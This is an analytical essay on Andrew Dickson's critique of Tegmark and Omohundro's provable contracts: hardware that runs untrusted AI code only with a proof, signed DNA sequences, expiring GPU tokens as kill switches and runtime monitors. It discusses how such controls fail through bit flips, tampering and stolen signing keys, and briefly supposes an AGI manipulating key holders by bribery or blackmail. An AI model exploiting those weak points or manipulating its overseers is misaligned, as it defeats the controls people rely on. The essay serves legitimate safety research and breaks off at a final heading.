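# Andrew Dickson's critique of provable contracts and provably compliant hardware

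## The proposal and the post that criticised it

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a program or circuit meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and small pieces of critical software. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending it to dangerous machines of every sort, from AI chips to DNA synthesizers, which would act only after secure hardware had checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys agreed rules. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. In his reply, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical machines, so the promised guarantees will not arrive in the near term.

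Addition is a good first example of what a proof can do. A program adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying where necessary. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, is that the output equals the sum for every pair of inputs. A proof can establish this for all pairs at once, whereas testing checks only the pairs someone runs. The proof shows that after any number of steps, the digits written so far plus the carry have the same total value as the digits read so far. This is true before the first step, when everything is zero. If it is true after one step, the rule for carrying makes it true after the next, so it is true at the end for every pair of inputs.

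In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described proving that a program no human wrote was correct. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add and used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language built for verification, to prove that the code correctly adds any two numbers, not just those in the training set. Tegmark called it a toy example, and it is one because the specification fits on a line and the proof does not cover the computer that runs the code.

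### From proof-carrying code to provable contracts

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. The kernel of an operating system, its privileged core, can gain speed by running outsiders' code inside itself, but it then needs some assurance that the code is safe. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) make the outsider responsible for providing that assurance. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and whoever writes the code ships it with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel itself derives from the code the statement that must be true for the code to be safe, then checks that the enclosed proof proves that statement.

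In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry holds a tag and a data word, and visiting code may change its own data word only if the tag is not zero. They wrote a seven-instruction program that adds one to the word where this is allowed, and generated the proof automatically. The checker, about five pages of C, validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds. If someone alters the code in transit, the statement to be proved will very probably change and the old proof will no longer apply. If the proof does still apply, the altered code is safe too. The kernel therefore doesn't need a signature or any information about who wrote the code. Necula explained in a follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, that the receiver must still trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of its own safety policy.

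These early policies were modest. Appel and Felten (2001) describe the original system as enforcing simple memory safety, which limits the addresses a program may read, write or execute. Tegmark and Omohundro want far more from the specification, writing of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human expert can) that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". They also want to apply the method to physical things as well as software.

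Their central term is the provable contract, a formal rule that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. The model is the blockchain "smart contract", in which cryptography ensures that agreed code runs correctly before a transaction goes through. A provable contract would apply the same kind of check to drones, robots, factories and GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The hardware may check a full proof or something as simple as a cryptographic signature.

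Provably compliant hardware is a physical device whose operation is governed by a provable contract. Tegmark and Omohundro give as examples a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. Provable meta-contracts are a level above contracts and restrict how anyone may create or change them. One might set the voting procedure for updates, and another might require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract at the highest level that encodes basic human values.

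The meaning of "provable contract" shifts somewhat. In the body of the 2023 paper, a provable contract governs actions by means of secure hardware, but in the paper's table of definitions, the contract is the secure hardware. Omohundro likewise used the term for a simple kind of provable hardware in an August 2024 comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* (2024). The inconsistency matters because the dispute with Dickson depends on the difference between a rule, which is a string of symbols, and a chip, which is not.

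### One request, step by step

Suppose a company wants to use a data-centre GPU of this kind to run a new program from a powerful AI that nobody trusts.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification that the GPU enforces, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. Several of the rules they suggest are simple. A program could have an expiry date, or a GPU could run only inside a given area. A GPU could also run only while a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens, so that it would shut down if the tokens stopped.

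The AI now has to produce two things, the code and a proof that running the code meets the specification. How it finds them does not matter. It might write the code directly, or a second AI might take apart a trained neural network and rewrite what the network has learned as conventional software. Either way the thing that finally runs is generally not a neural network, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. (Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call this part of the vision controversial.)

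The GPU receives the code and the proof, and a small checker there tests whether each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules, so it needs no information about why the AI wrote what it did. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an existing checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

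If the proof is valid and proves the required statement, the GPU runs the program, and the operating system can store the result to avoid checking the same code twice. If the check fails, the GPU does not run the program. This rules out even a perfectly safe program if the AI can find no proof for it. Omohundro accepts this consequence. He wrote in a comment on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* that an AI that cannot supply the proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

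The proposal relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one may be beyond any human, but anyone can check it with little computation once it exists. Tegmark compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. People therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the program or its proof.

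One such GPU would prevent little by itself, since the company could run its program on another machine. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards that bind every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, and for networks of contracts around every sensitive device. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the GPUs, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any stage. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

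### Why proof, and how strong the claim is

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because the adversary may be cleverer than the testers, who find the faults they think to look for. They accept that evaluations are necessary, but say these can only reveal problems, not show that there are none. Tegmark said that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent opponent or a person using a superintelligence. In their paper, the two support this by arguing from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property with no proof must have some way of failing, which a capable enough AI may well find.

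They write that a device under a provable contract complies because it is "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". For software, they compare the guarantee to a law of nature, saying that the hardware could no more run non-compliant code than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine. Tegmark repeated the point in December 2023, when he distinguished between proof that might persuade a judge and proof that the laws of physics rule out harm.

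The same paper ends with a list of unsolved problems, several of which concern this step. Nobody had yet built a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware. The authors say any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but someone must still bound the approximation errors and derive limits on behaviour from them. They also ask for formal models of tamper detection and for proofs that bad outcomes have probabilities below a stated limit. The "physically impossible" sentence therefore describes a finished system, but the hardware half of that system was still a research programme in 2023. Tegmark also demanded something milder in the talk, that it should be illegal to build AGI without at least quantitative bounds on its safety.

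### Dickson's post

In May 2024 seventeen authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier that certifies the AI against both. Dickson replied to both papers in a post on the forum LessWrong on 20 August 2024. He reads their advocates as mostly hoping for failure rates of effectively zero. That reading fits the 2023 paper's language better than the later framework, whose specifications can set a bound on the probability of harm.

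Dickson does not deny that formal verification works. He expects it to go on removing bugs from important software, and to help make drones and self-driving cars safer. What he denies is that a guarantee about code extends to what a deployed machine does in the world. He reaches five numbered conclusions:

1. Nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, but at best guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.
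2. Nobody will obtain strong proofs against threats that are hard to model formally, and these include most or all of the threats that matter most.
3. For most AI threats, the detailed data about starting conditions that such proofs require will not be available in the near term.
4. Major help from AI with all this will come only with artificial superintelligence, if it comes at all.
5. Any "proof" about a physically deployed system will need intensive, continuous physical inspection to back it up.

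In Limitation 4, Dickson responds to the objection that AI will soon do the proving for us. He grants that AI is likely to help with theorem proving, but he thinks the bottleneck comes earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm, where millions of hours of expert work have not been enough. This argument, like the post's overall thesis, is a forecast about timing. Dickson does not try to show that physical guarantees will always be impossible.

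Dickson quotes the passages in which Tegmark and Omohundro make their largest claims for provably compliant hardware, and he argues from the examples of DNA synthesizers, drones, self-driving cars and chatbots. He does not analyse provable contracts by name, nor does he discuss tamper detection or deliberate physical attacks on chips. He comes closest under Limitation 5, where he asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same transistors and wires, no secret backdoors and no manufacturing defects. He does not go on to consider someone opening the device a year later and changing it. Omohundro brought up tamper sensing in his replies beneath the post. Applying Dickson's reasoning to attacks on a contract-checking chip therefore means extending it, which requires further arguments.

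### The guarantee as four premises

Neither Tegmark and Omohundro nor Dickson sets out the guarantee as a chain of premises. What follows is a reconstruction, for the case of a chip that enforces a rule in order to prevent some harm. The harm cannot come about through that chip if all four of these are true:

1. The rule excludes the harm.
2. The code and the chip design provably obey the rule, in a mathematical model.
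3. The physical chip behaves as the model says.
4. The device in use is the one described, and it stays so under attack.

In the example of the GPU that needs a regulator's tokens, each can fail while the others hold. If the regulator issues tokens for a program that turns out to be dangerous, the GPU follows its rule exactly and the harm still happens. A design error might let the GPU accept an expired token, which is the kind of fault a proof can exclude. Even if the design is sound, a memory cell in the chip can lose its value at the wrong moment. And a chip that worked perfectly when it left the factory is no use if someone has since replaced it or rewired the part that reads the tokens.

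Deduction alone establishes only premise 2, which Dickson hardly disputes. His arguments about modelling viruses and human bodies count against premise 1, and the distinction between symbols and machines counts against premise 3. The call for inspections counts against the first half of premise 4, that the device is the one described. He does not address the second half, that it stays so under attack.

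## What a provable contract would have to say

Dickson's main example is the DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds strands of DNA from a file listing their letters. A provable contract for this machine could be a strong one, "make nothing harmful to humans", or a weak one, "make only sequences that an authority has signed".

Under the strong contract, the machine makes a sequence *s* only after checking that no use of *s* by anyone will harm a person. Under the weak contract, it checks only that the file comes with a valid digital signature for *s*. Any laptop can check a signature in well under a second, but nobody knows how to check that a sequence is harmless.

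### Proving that DNA is harmless

A proof that a genetic sequence is harmless would need a definition of harm and a model of how the sequence could cause it. Under Limitation 2, Dickson points out that a sequence can do harm in more than one way. It might encode the genome of a new virus, or someone might insert it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He argues that the question is still too hard when limited to viruses, because precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years.

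He compares this with a 2022 simulation in which researchers at the University of Illinois modeled a single cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. To keep the problem tractable, they chose a minimal cell, a bacterium pared down to little more than the genes it needs. (Dickson later calls it a human cell, a mistake that weakens his own case.) A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never interacted, simulating one body for one year would therefore take about 10^18 times as much work. Newer records make little difference, because even a simulation a million times larger than the one from 2022 would fall short by a factor of about a trillion.

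In Limitation 3, Dickson adds that even a perfect simulator needs the body's starting state as input. His example is a map of a fragment of human brain that Google scientists finished in 2024. The fragment measured one cubic millimetre and held about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections between neurons, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. The fragment was about a millionth of a brain, so a map of a whole one at the same level of detail would take up some 1.4 billion terabytes. People also had to correct the map by hand, and they had done so for only some hundreds of cells. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of the entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of starting conditions in a footnote, where they suggest inferring them from data with conservative allowances for uncertainty, but Dickson complains that they take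 it no further.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Requiring synthesizers to verify that DNA is safe for humans, he says, is asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, and researchers recently found that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, without having much idea what it does there. A proof would also have to go down to the level of quantum chemistry. The thousand years is rhetorical, but Hatfield-Dodds identifies a different gap from Dickson's. Dickson's numbers are about computing power and measurement, which could improve quickly, while Hatfield-Dodds is describing mechanisms that nobody has discovered, which a faster computer couldn't simulate.

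The same difficulty arises in software. One commenter on Dickson's post, a self-described proponent of proof-carrying code, gave an example. It is quite feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that rule concerns only what the program itself does. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a sequence of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break. "Make nothing harmful to humans" is also a rule about effects elsewhere, and it involves systems that people understand much less well than databases.

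Still, Dickson goes too far in saying that only a complete simulation would do. Omohundro made the general point in the comments, using an oscillator such as a mass on a spring. Its position *x* obeys the equation *mx″ = −kx*, where *m* is the mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. One could simulate the motion step by step forever, but the energy, *E = ½mv² + ½kx²*, where *v* is the velocity, never changes, because its rate of change is *v(mx″ + kx)* and the equation of motion makes that zero. The term *½kx²* can therefore never exceed *E*, which guarantees, without any simulation, that the mass never gets further than *√(2E/k)* from the centre. We have no comparable quantity for a virus in a human body, and there is no obvious reason to expect one.

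*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, gives a more developed answer to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. A model can be useful without being exact, provided that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety guarantee without predicting the exact temperature or needing complete data about the starting state. The post cites a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot played well enough to beat most people, although the post concedes that the simplification had no certified error bound. It suggests that a monitor could compare the model with incoming data and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged.

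I think this is right about temperatures but helps little with DNA. A monitor would detect that the model was wrong about a virus only after somebody had made the virus and it had begun to infect people. One can always keep the model correct by making it more cautious, up to the point where it treats every sequence as possibly dangerous unless people have already shown that it's safe. But a synthesizer that follows such a model is in effect working from a list of approved sequences, which is more or less the weak contract.

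### Checking a signature instead

Omohundro replied to Dickson that the weak contract is the sort of thing he and Tegmark have in mind. He sees a need for provable technology "at a much simpler and lower level" than predicting harm. He wrote that anyone can buy a synthesizer for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes, and that the complete smallpox sequence is available. He suggested that a governing body could sign the sequences it considers safe, and synthesizers would make only those. The signature might come from a secure government database or from a committee that oversees new research.

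The authority would keep a secret key and publish a matching public key, which manufacturers would build into their synthesizers. To approve a sequence, the authority combines its letters with the secret key to produce a number, the signature. The synthesizer then puts the sequence, the signature and the public key through a test that succeeds only if the matching secret key produced that signature for exactly those letters. If someone changes a single letter, the test fails. No biology enters into any of this, so Limitations 2 and 3 don't apply. (Whether the owner could open the machine and remove the test is a question about premises 3 and 4.)

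Another commenter went further than Omohundro and accused Dickson of attacking a straw man. The commenter argued that Dickson had replaced the actual proposal with a far more ambitious one, simulating entire human bodies, and then shown that the ambitious one was hopeless. The commenter quoted a passage from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* about synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", a much narrower requirement than harmlessness.

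The 2023 paper does not fully support this. In their bioterrorism scenario, Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". The synthesizer itself needs only "a proof of safety", which they leave undefined, so a generous reader could take that to mean a signature. (Hatfield-Dodds treats the two requirements as one.) But the rule for the design AI is the strong contract on any reading, as is the demand for an AI that "never invents bioweapons". Dalrymple and colleagues also give an example of a synthesizer that comes with a proof that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Such a bound is weaker than certainty, but calculating it still requires a model of harm. Dickson was entitled to test the strong contract because the people he quoted had proposed it.

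The charge is fairer as a complaint about what Dickson left out. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and turn to problems that are easier to specify, like making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. In their FAQ, they argue that provable safety isn't premature, even though nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans", because rules that are easy to state can already bring large gains, for instance in cybersecurity. Dickson doesn't discuss this argument, and his evidence about cells and brains doesn't bear on it. He makes a strong case against their paper's most ambitious promises but hardly any case against starting with the easier problems, as they recommend.

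### What the weak contract leaves to people

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the secret key approved a sequence. It is evidence that the sequence is safe only to the extent that the authority took care in approving it. Premise 1 therefore depends on an institution, and the proof can't make up for the institution's mistakes.

Somebody has to decide who may sign, and for whom. *Is that DNA dangerous*, by Alexanian and Langenkamp, who build DNA screening tools, recalls the case of Larry Wayne Harris, a trained microbiologist and former member of a white supremacist group. In May 1995, police in Ohio came to his door with a warrant to search for the bacterium that causes bubonic plague. They came because of a phone call from a worried employee at a laboratory supply company. An authority that considered only professional training might well have approved Harris. A careful one would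 have to notice that something seemed wrong, as the employee did, and nobody has a formal rule for doing that.

Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. A list of forbidden pathogens, as in the passage the commenter quoted, lets ordinary research go on without permission, but it won't include a virus that an AI has just invented, which is the attack in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario. A list of permitted sequences would stop the new virus, along with every harmless new sequence until someone has reviewed it. The reviewers then face the question that Dickson says no proof can answer in the near term. They can answer it with judgement and a margin for caution, much as biosafety committees do now. Neither kind of list stops a buyer from obtaining several innocent-looking pieces and joining them.

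The secret key is a further problem. Anyone who steals it, or who bribes or deceives the people in charge of it, can approve anything, and the synthesizer would then make smallpox while complying with its contract. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn, when discussing nuclear weapons, that AGI will probably be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that small groups with too much power become targets. A committee with a signing key is such a group. A meta-contract could make an illegitimate approval harder to get, for example by requiring signatures from several bodies in different countries, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. But it would not prevent an honest mistake that every signatory shares.

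### Contracts for chips

The rules that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest for AI chips and the programs on them resemble the weak contract. In each case the rule is a comparison that a first-year programming student could write:

| Contract | The program runs only if | People still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | the chip's clock shows a time before the program's expiry date | how long to allow |
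| Location limit | the chip's GPS module places it inside a permitted area | which areas to permit |
| Token supply | the chip has tokens left to spend | which projects get tokens, and how many |
| Kill switch | the chip's newest token has not expired | when to stop issuing tokens |

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the token idea to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. The regulator could turn this into a kill switch by making the tokens expire quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape the laboratory.

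How well these rules satisfy premise 1 depends on the harm one has in mind. If the worry is that chips will run in a country that isn't supposed to have them, the location limit nearly defines the harm, so the rules satisfy premise 1 well. But all four rules permit an AI to design a weapon, since a program can do that before its expiry date, inside the permitted area and with plenty of tokens. A regulator could use the kill switch, but only after someone notices what is going on, and if tokens last an hour, the program may keep running for up to an hour after the regulator acts. These contracts give people control over when and where computation happens, but the proof doesn't ensure that they use that control well.

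The same list of suggestions includes Asimov-style laws, which are general principles for how an AI should behave. Tegmark and Omohundro ask which principles can be made precise enough to serve as specifications, but they don't answer the question.

### The proposal in 2025

Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* describes provable contracts in more general terms. A contract states its constraints in a formal language such as Lean, which mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs, and it can bind several participants at once. The checking software may run on secure hardware or on a blockchain. His examples include auctions, negotiations and elections, which already have written rules of procedure. He also suggests that bodies like the US standards agency NIST could write contracts for security and share them widely.

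Omohundro claims that people can encode "any precise constraint" in this way. Dickson could agree, because his objection to the strong contract is that nobody can state it precisely. To get more precise rules, Omohundro proposes having AI translate the manuals and textbooks of each discipline into formal language. He expects this to take enormous effort, and says that writing effective contracts will be a largely new discipline. Faster translation would help in fields where the textbooks already contain the answer, but it wouldn't show which of the sequences that nobody has yet made would be dangerous, because no textbook contains that information.

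Even a good textbook of design rules may not protect against an adversary. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro cited bridges, which engineers build to detailed design rules and which rarely fall down. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices are unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed modelling the adversary as well and proving that nothing it could do would break the design. That is at least imaginable for a bridge, but for a synthesizer under the strong contract it would mean modelling everything an adversary could do with a strand of DNA.

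The 2025 essay also rejects keeping "humans in the loop", on the grounds that people are too slow to control AGI and too easy to blackmail or bribe. Omohundro wants humans to "define the loop" instead, by writing the contract in advance and letting machines enforce it. A database of sequences that people have already approved fits that description. But the other source of signatures he offered Dickson, a committee that approves new research, puts people back in the loop for sequences that nobody has seen before.

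## What a proof about code or a chip leaves assumed

A device can misbehave even with a perfect specification and a flawless proof. The GPU that runs only while its newest token is valid might store the token's expiry time as a number of seconds since the chip first started up. A proof can establish that the circuit compares this number with the clock and stops every program once the clock has passed it. But the proof relies on the memory returning the number the circuit last wrote there. If the stored bit worth 2^30 seconds flips from 0 to 1, the token lasts 34 years longer than the regulator intended.

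Formal verification always proves a conditional statement: if the assumptions *A* are true, the device obeys the specification *S*. A proof checker can confirm that *S* follows from *A*, but not that *A* is true, because *A* includes claims about the physical device, such as "this memory cell keeps its value". People have to support those claims by testing, inspection and knowledge of materials. If *A* is false, the proof establishes nothing about what the device will do. In the chain of four premises, premise 2 is the conditional statement and premise 3 is the claim that *A* is true of the actual chip. Dickson's Limitation 1 is, in effect, that premise 3 won't be as certain as premise 2 any time soon.

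### The Mars lander

Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. He writes that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out the software failing because of a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

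Dickson's figures come from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* by Biswal and Annavarapu (2021), who counted 33 failed probes and 33 successful ones between 1960 and 2020. They put 9 percent of the failures in each of two software categories, which Dickson rounds up to 20 percent in total. Some of these failures had little to do with bugs. The categories include wrong commands that people sent to the probe, and in two of the six cases the first fault was in hardware (an antenna and a gyroscope). The failure rate of one half is also a poor guide to a modern NASA mission, since 71 percent of the lost probes were Soviet, many of them from the 1960s and 1970s. Dickson's remark about the transistor has the best support, because the paper lists a transistor as the first fault in four losses, those of Mariner 8, Mars 4, Mars 6 and Mars 7.

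But he is wrong about what JPL verified. His source, Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, is an article from the maker of the verification tool. It describes checks on the design of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, also lists a JPL engineer as "FPGA verification lead" for the lander's vision system. The chip processed images for the navigation system. According to NASA JPL's *Tricky Terrain*, that system compared photographs of the ground with onboard maps and steered the craft around hazards. A separate processor discarded false landmark matches and estimated the craft's state, and Hupcey and Campbell mention no proof about that processor's software.

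The correction doesn't weaken Dickson's argument, because the proof covered even less of the lander than he thought, and a chip design is closer to provably compliant hardware than a program is. The article also contains a good example of a physical assumption. Parts of the FPGA ran on different clocks, so one part could read a signal from another while it was changing. The register that stores the signal can then hover between 0 and 1 before settling unpredictably. A model in which every register holds either 0 or 1 doesn't include that state. JPL's engineers added synchronisation circuits, which make it extremely rare, but not impossible, for the trouble to spread.

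### What seL4 assumes

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core). Its developers list what their proofs take for granted in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no device writes directly into memory where it shouldn't. They also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it stays within its operating conditions. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers say that real hardware has others, such as the timing of operations.

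The list of assumptions has become shorter over the years. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The kernel's developers later removed that assumption by checking the compiler's output, and they think the assumptions about the assembly and start-up code could be removed too. But they expect that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. They write that even with mathematical proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which is the same point as Limitation 1.

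seL4's developers don't regard the proof's remaining assumptions as a defeat. Someone who wants to trust seL4 can examine a short list of specific claims instead of many thousands of lines of code. Dickson gives this large practical gain little attention.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro give an argument that seems to show that safety requires proof. Let *T* be a list of axioms describing a device, and let *P* be a safety property. A model of *T* is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if *P* is true in every model of *T*, then *P* has a proof from *T*. So if *P* has no proof from *T*, it is false in at least one model of *T*. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states, and conclude that without a proof there must be some way to violate the property.

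The model in which *P* fails need not be the device, though. Suppose *T* contains only the information that a counter starts at an even number and goes up by two at each tick, and *P* is that it never shows 6. There is no proof of *P*, because a counter that starts at 0 will reach 6. But a counter that starts at 10 also satisfies *T*, and it's perfectly safe. The point about finite states repairs this if *T* describes one finite machine completely, with its starting state and every possible step. One could then in principle go through all the states it can reach, and either find a violation or finish with a proof. (In practice the number of states may be far too large.)

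No such repair is available when *T* is false of the device. The theorem guarantees the property only for structures that satisfy the axioms, and a chip with a faulty memory cell doesn't satisfy the axiom that its memory cells keep their values. The chip can therefore violate the property even if the proof is valid. Omohundro overlooks this in the comments beneath Dickson's post, where he says that any safety property a system actually has must have a formal proof. This is true if "system" means a complete mathematical description, but not if it means the physical machine. His argument does give a reason to look for proofs, since an adversary can exploit a flaw in the model. Once a proof has ruled out those flaws, the adversary has good reason to attack the assumptions.

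### Known physics and layers of models

Omohundro begins his answer to Limitation 1 by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. These theories have held up in experiments at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. If Carroll is right, the theories already give us true axioms.

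One commenter objected that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena from these laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take much of their data from experiments, and overbuild to suppress whatever the approximations miss. Another commenter defended Carroll, arguing that an imaginary computer of unlimited power could work out the freezing point of water from the Standard Model, but added that the critic was probably right about formal verification. I think this is correct, because a proof about a chip relies on facts such as a certain kind of memory cell keeping its value at 80 degrees, and true laws of particle physics don't help unless someone can derive the cell's behaviour from them.

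Omohundro's account of engineering practice is more persuasive. Chip designers work with a stack of models, from the digital circuit down to its physical layout, and from there to electrodynamics and the physics of materials. If the layout follows the factory's design rules, the chip will normally behave as the digital model predicts. People can therefore derive or test an assumption made at one level by using the level below. The lowest level still depends on measurements, and Omohundro names an attack, Rowhammer, that crosses from one level to another.

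He also points out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. For example, it may be impossible to predict how long a search for a logic puzzle's solution will take, but if the designer adds a time limit and a safe fallback, the whole program has a provable limit on its running time.

One commenter cited Jean-Baptiste Jeannin's 2015 verification of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system now in use. Another looked at the paper and reported that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that planes respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. The result is still worth having, but it is a guarantee about an approximation, as Limitation 1 predicts.

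In another exchange, Omohundro brought up the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The commenter wrote that the proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures." He said the aim is to put accurate bounds on their probability, limit the damage and make them harder for an adversary to trigger. That position is much closer to Dickson's than to the 2023 paper's "provably physically impossible".

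Cryptographers cannot prove that there are functions which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so they assume it as an axiom. Omohundro would treat the assumptions of physics in the same way, keeping them few and standard so that many people test them. He accepts that axioms which turn out to be false "can undo the guarantees about anything which depended on them". He would like a justified probability for each assumption, but he doubts that the philosophical groundwork for this exists.

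### Certainty or a small probability

Agustín Martínez Suñé, another commenter, thought Dickson had unfairly described the guaranteed safe AI framework as a search for zero failure rates, since its specifications can be probabilistic and its verifier need not produce a full formal proof. Dickson answered that Tegmark and Omohundro mention probability only in the list of open problems near the end of their paper. More importantly, he argued, the cases people care about require near certainty. If a DNA synthesizer produces a bioweapon even 1 percent of the time, adversaries will exploit it. He also suspected that a proof giving 50 percent confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one giving almost 100 percent, and he invited counterexamples.

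Martínez Suñé is right about the framework, and Dickson is right that 1 percent is too much. But there is a lot of room between 1 percent and zero, and few people would reject a bound of one in a billion. The trouble is obtaining such a number for a physical device. For any harm *H*, the rules of probability give

*P(H) ≤ P(H if A is true) + P(A is false)*.

A proof can make the first term on the right very small or even zero, but the second term has to be estimated from evidence about the device. Claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of failure therefore requires almost that much confidence that all the physical assumptions hold.

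Suppose testing has shown that the assumptions fail on 1 device in 10,000, and that devices fail independently of each other. That might be good enough for a single device, but across 10,000 devices the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. Independence is itself doubtful, since devices from one production line can share a fault. An adversary who can identify a faulty device needs only that one, and if an adversary can cause the fault, the rate of 1 in 10,000 from ordinary use doesn't show how likely a failure is.

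Nora Ammann addressed the dispute in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025). She considers Dickson's choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false one. One can prove that two subsystems will never operate at the same time, or that there is at most a 1 percent chance of a subsystem exceeding 15 degrees. A weaker kind of proof shows that a calculated bound will become correct if the computation runs for long enough. She agrees that all these guarantees are relative to a model. But she argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least lets people inspect them. This is a good reason to fund the research, which is what she is arguing for, but the guarantees still depend on those assumptions.

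She has a better answer to the part of Limitation 1 about "short periods of time". Suppose an untrusted AI flies a drone that also has a simple, trusted autopilot. Before each move, a checker works out whether the autopilot could still land the drone safely afterwards. If not, the autopilot takes over. The checker only has to look a couple of steps ahead, yet the drone can stay safe for the whole flight, provided the autopilot works and the model of the drone's motion is right over those steps.

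In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called Ammann's plan for runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee". But a monitor makes sense if the guarantee is conditional, because it tests the assumptions while the machine is running. Safety then depends on the monitor detecting the problem in time, which is another physical assumption.

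### What AI has changed

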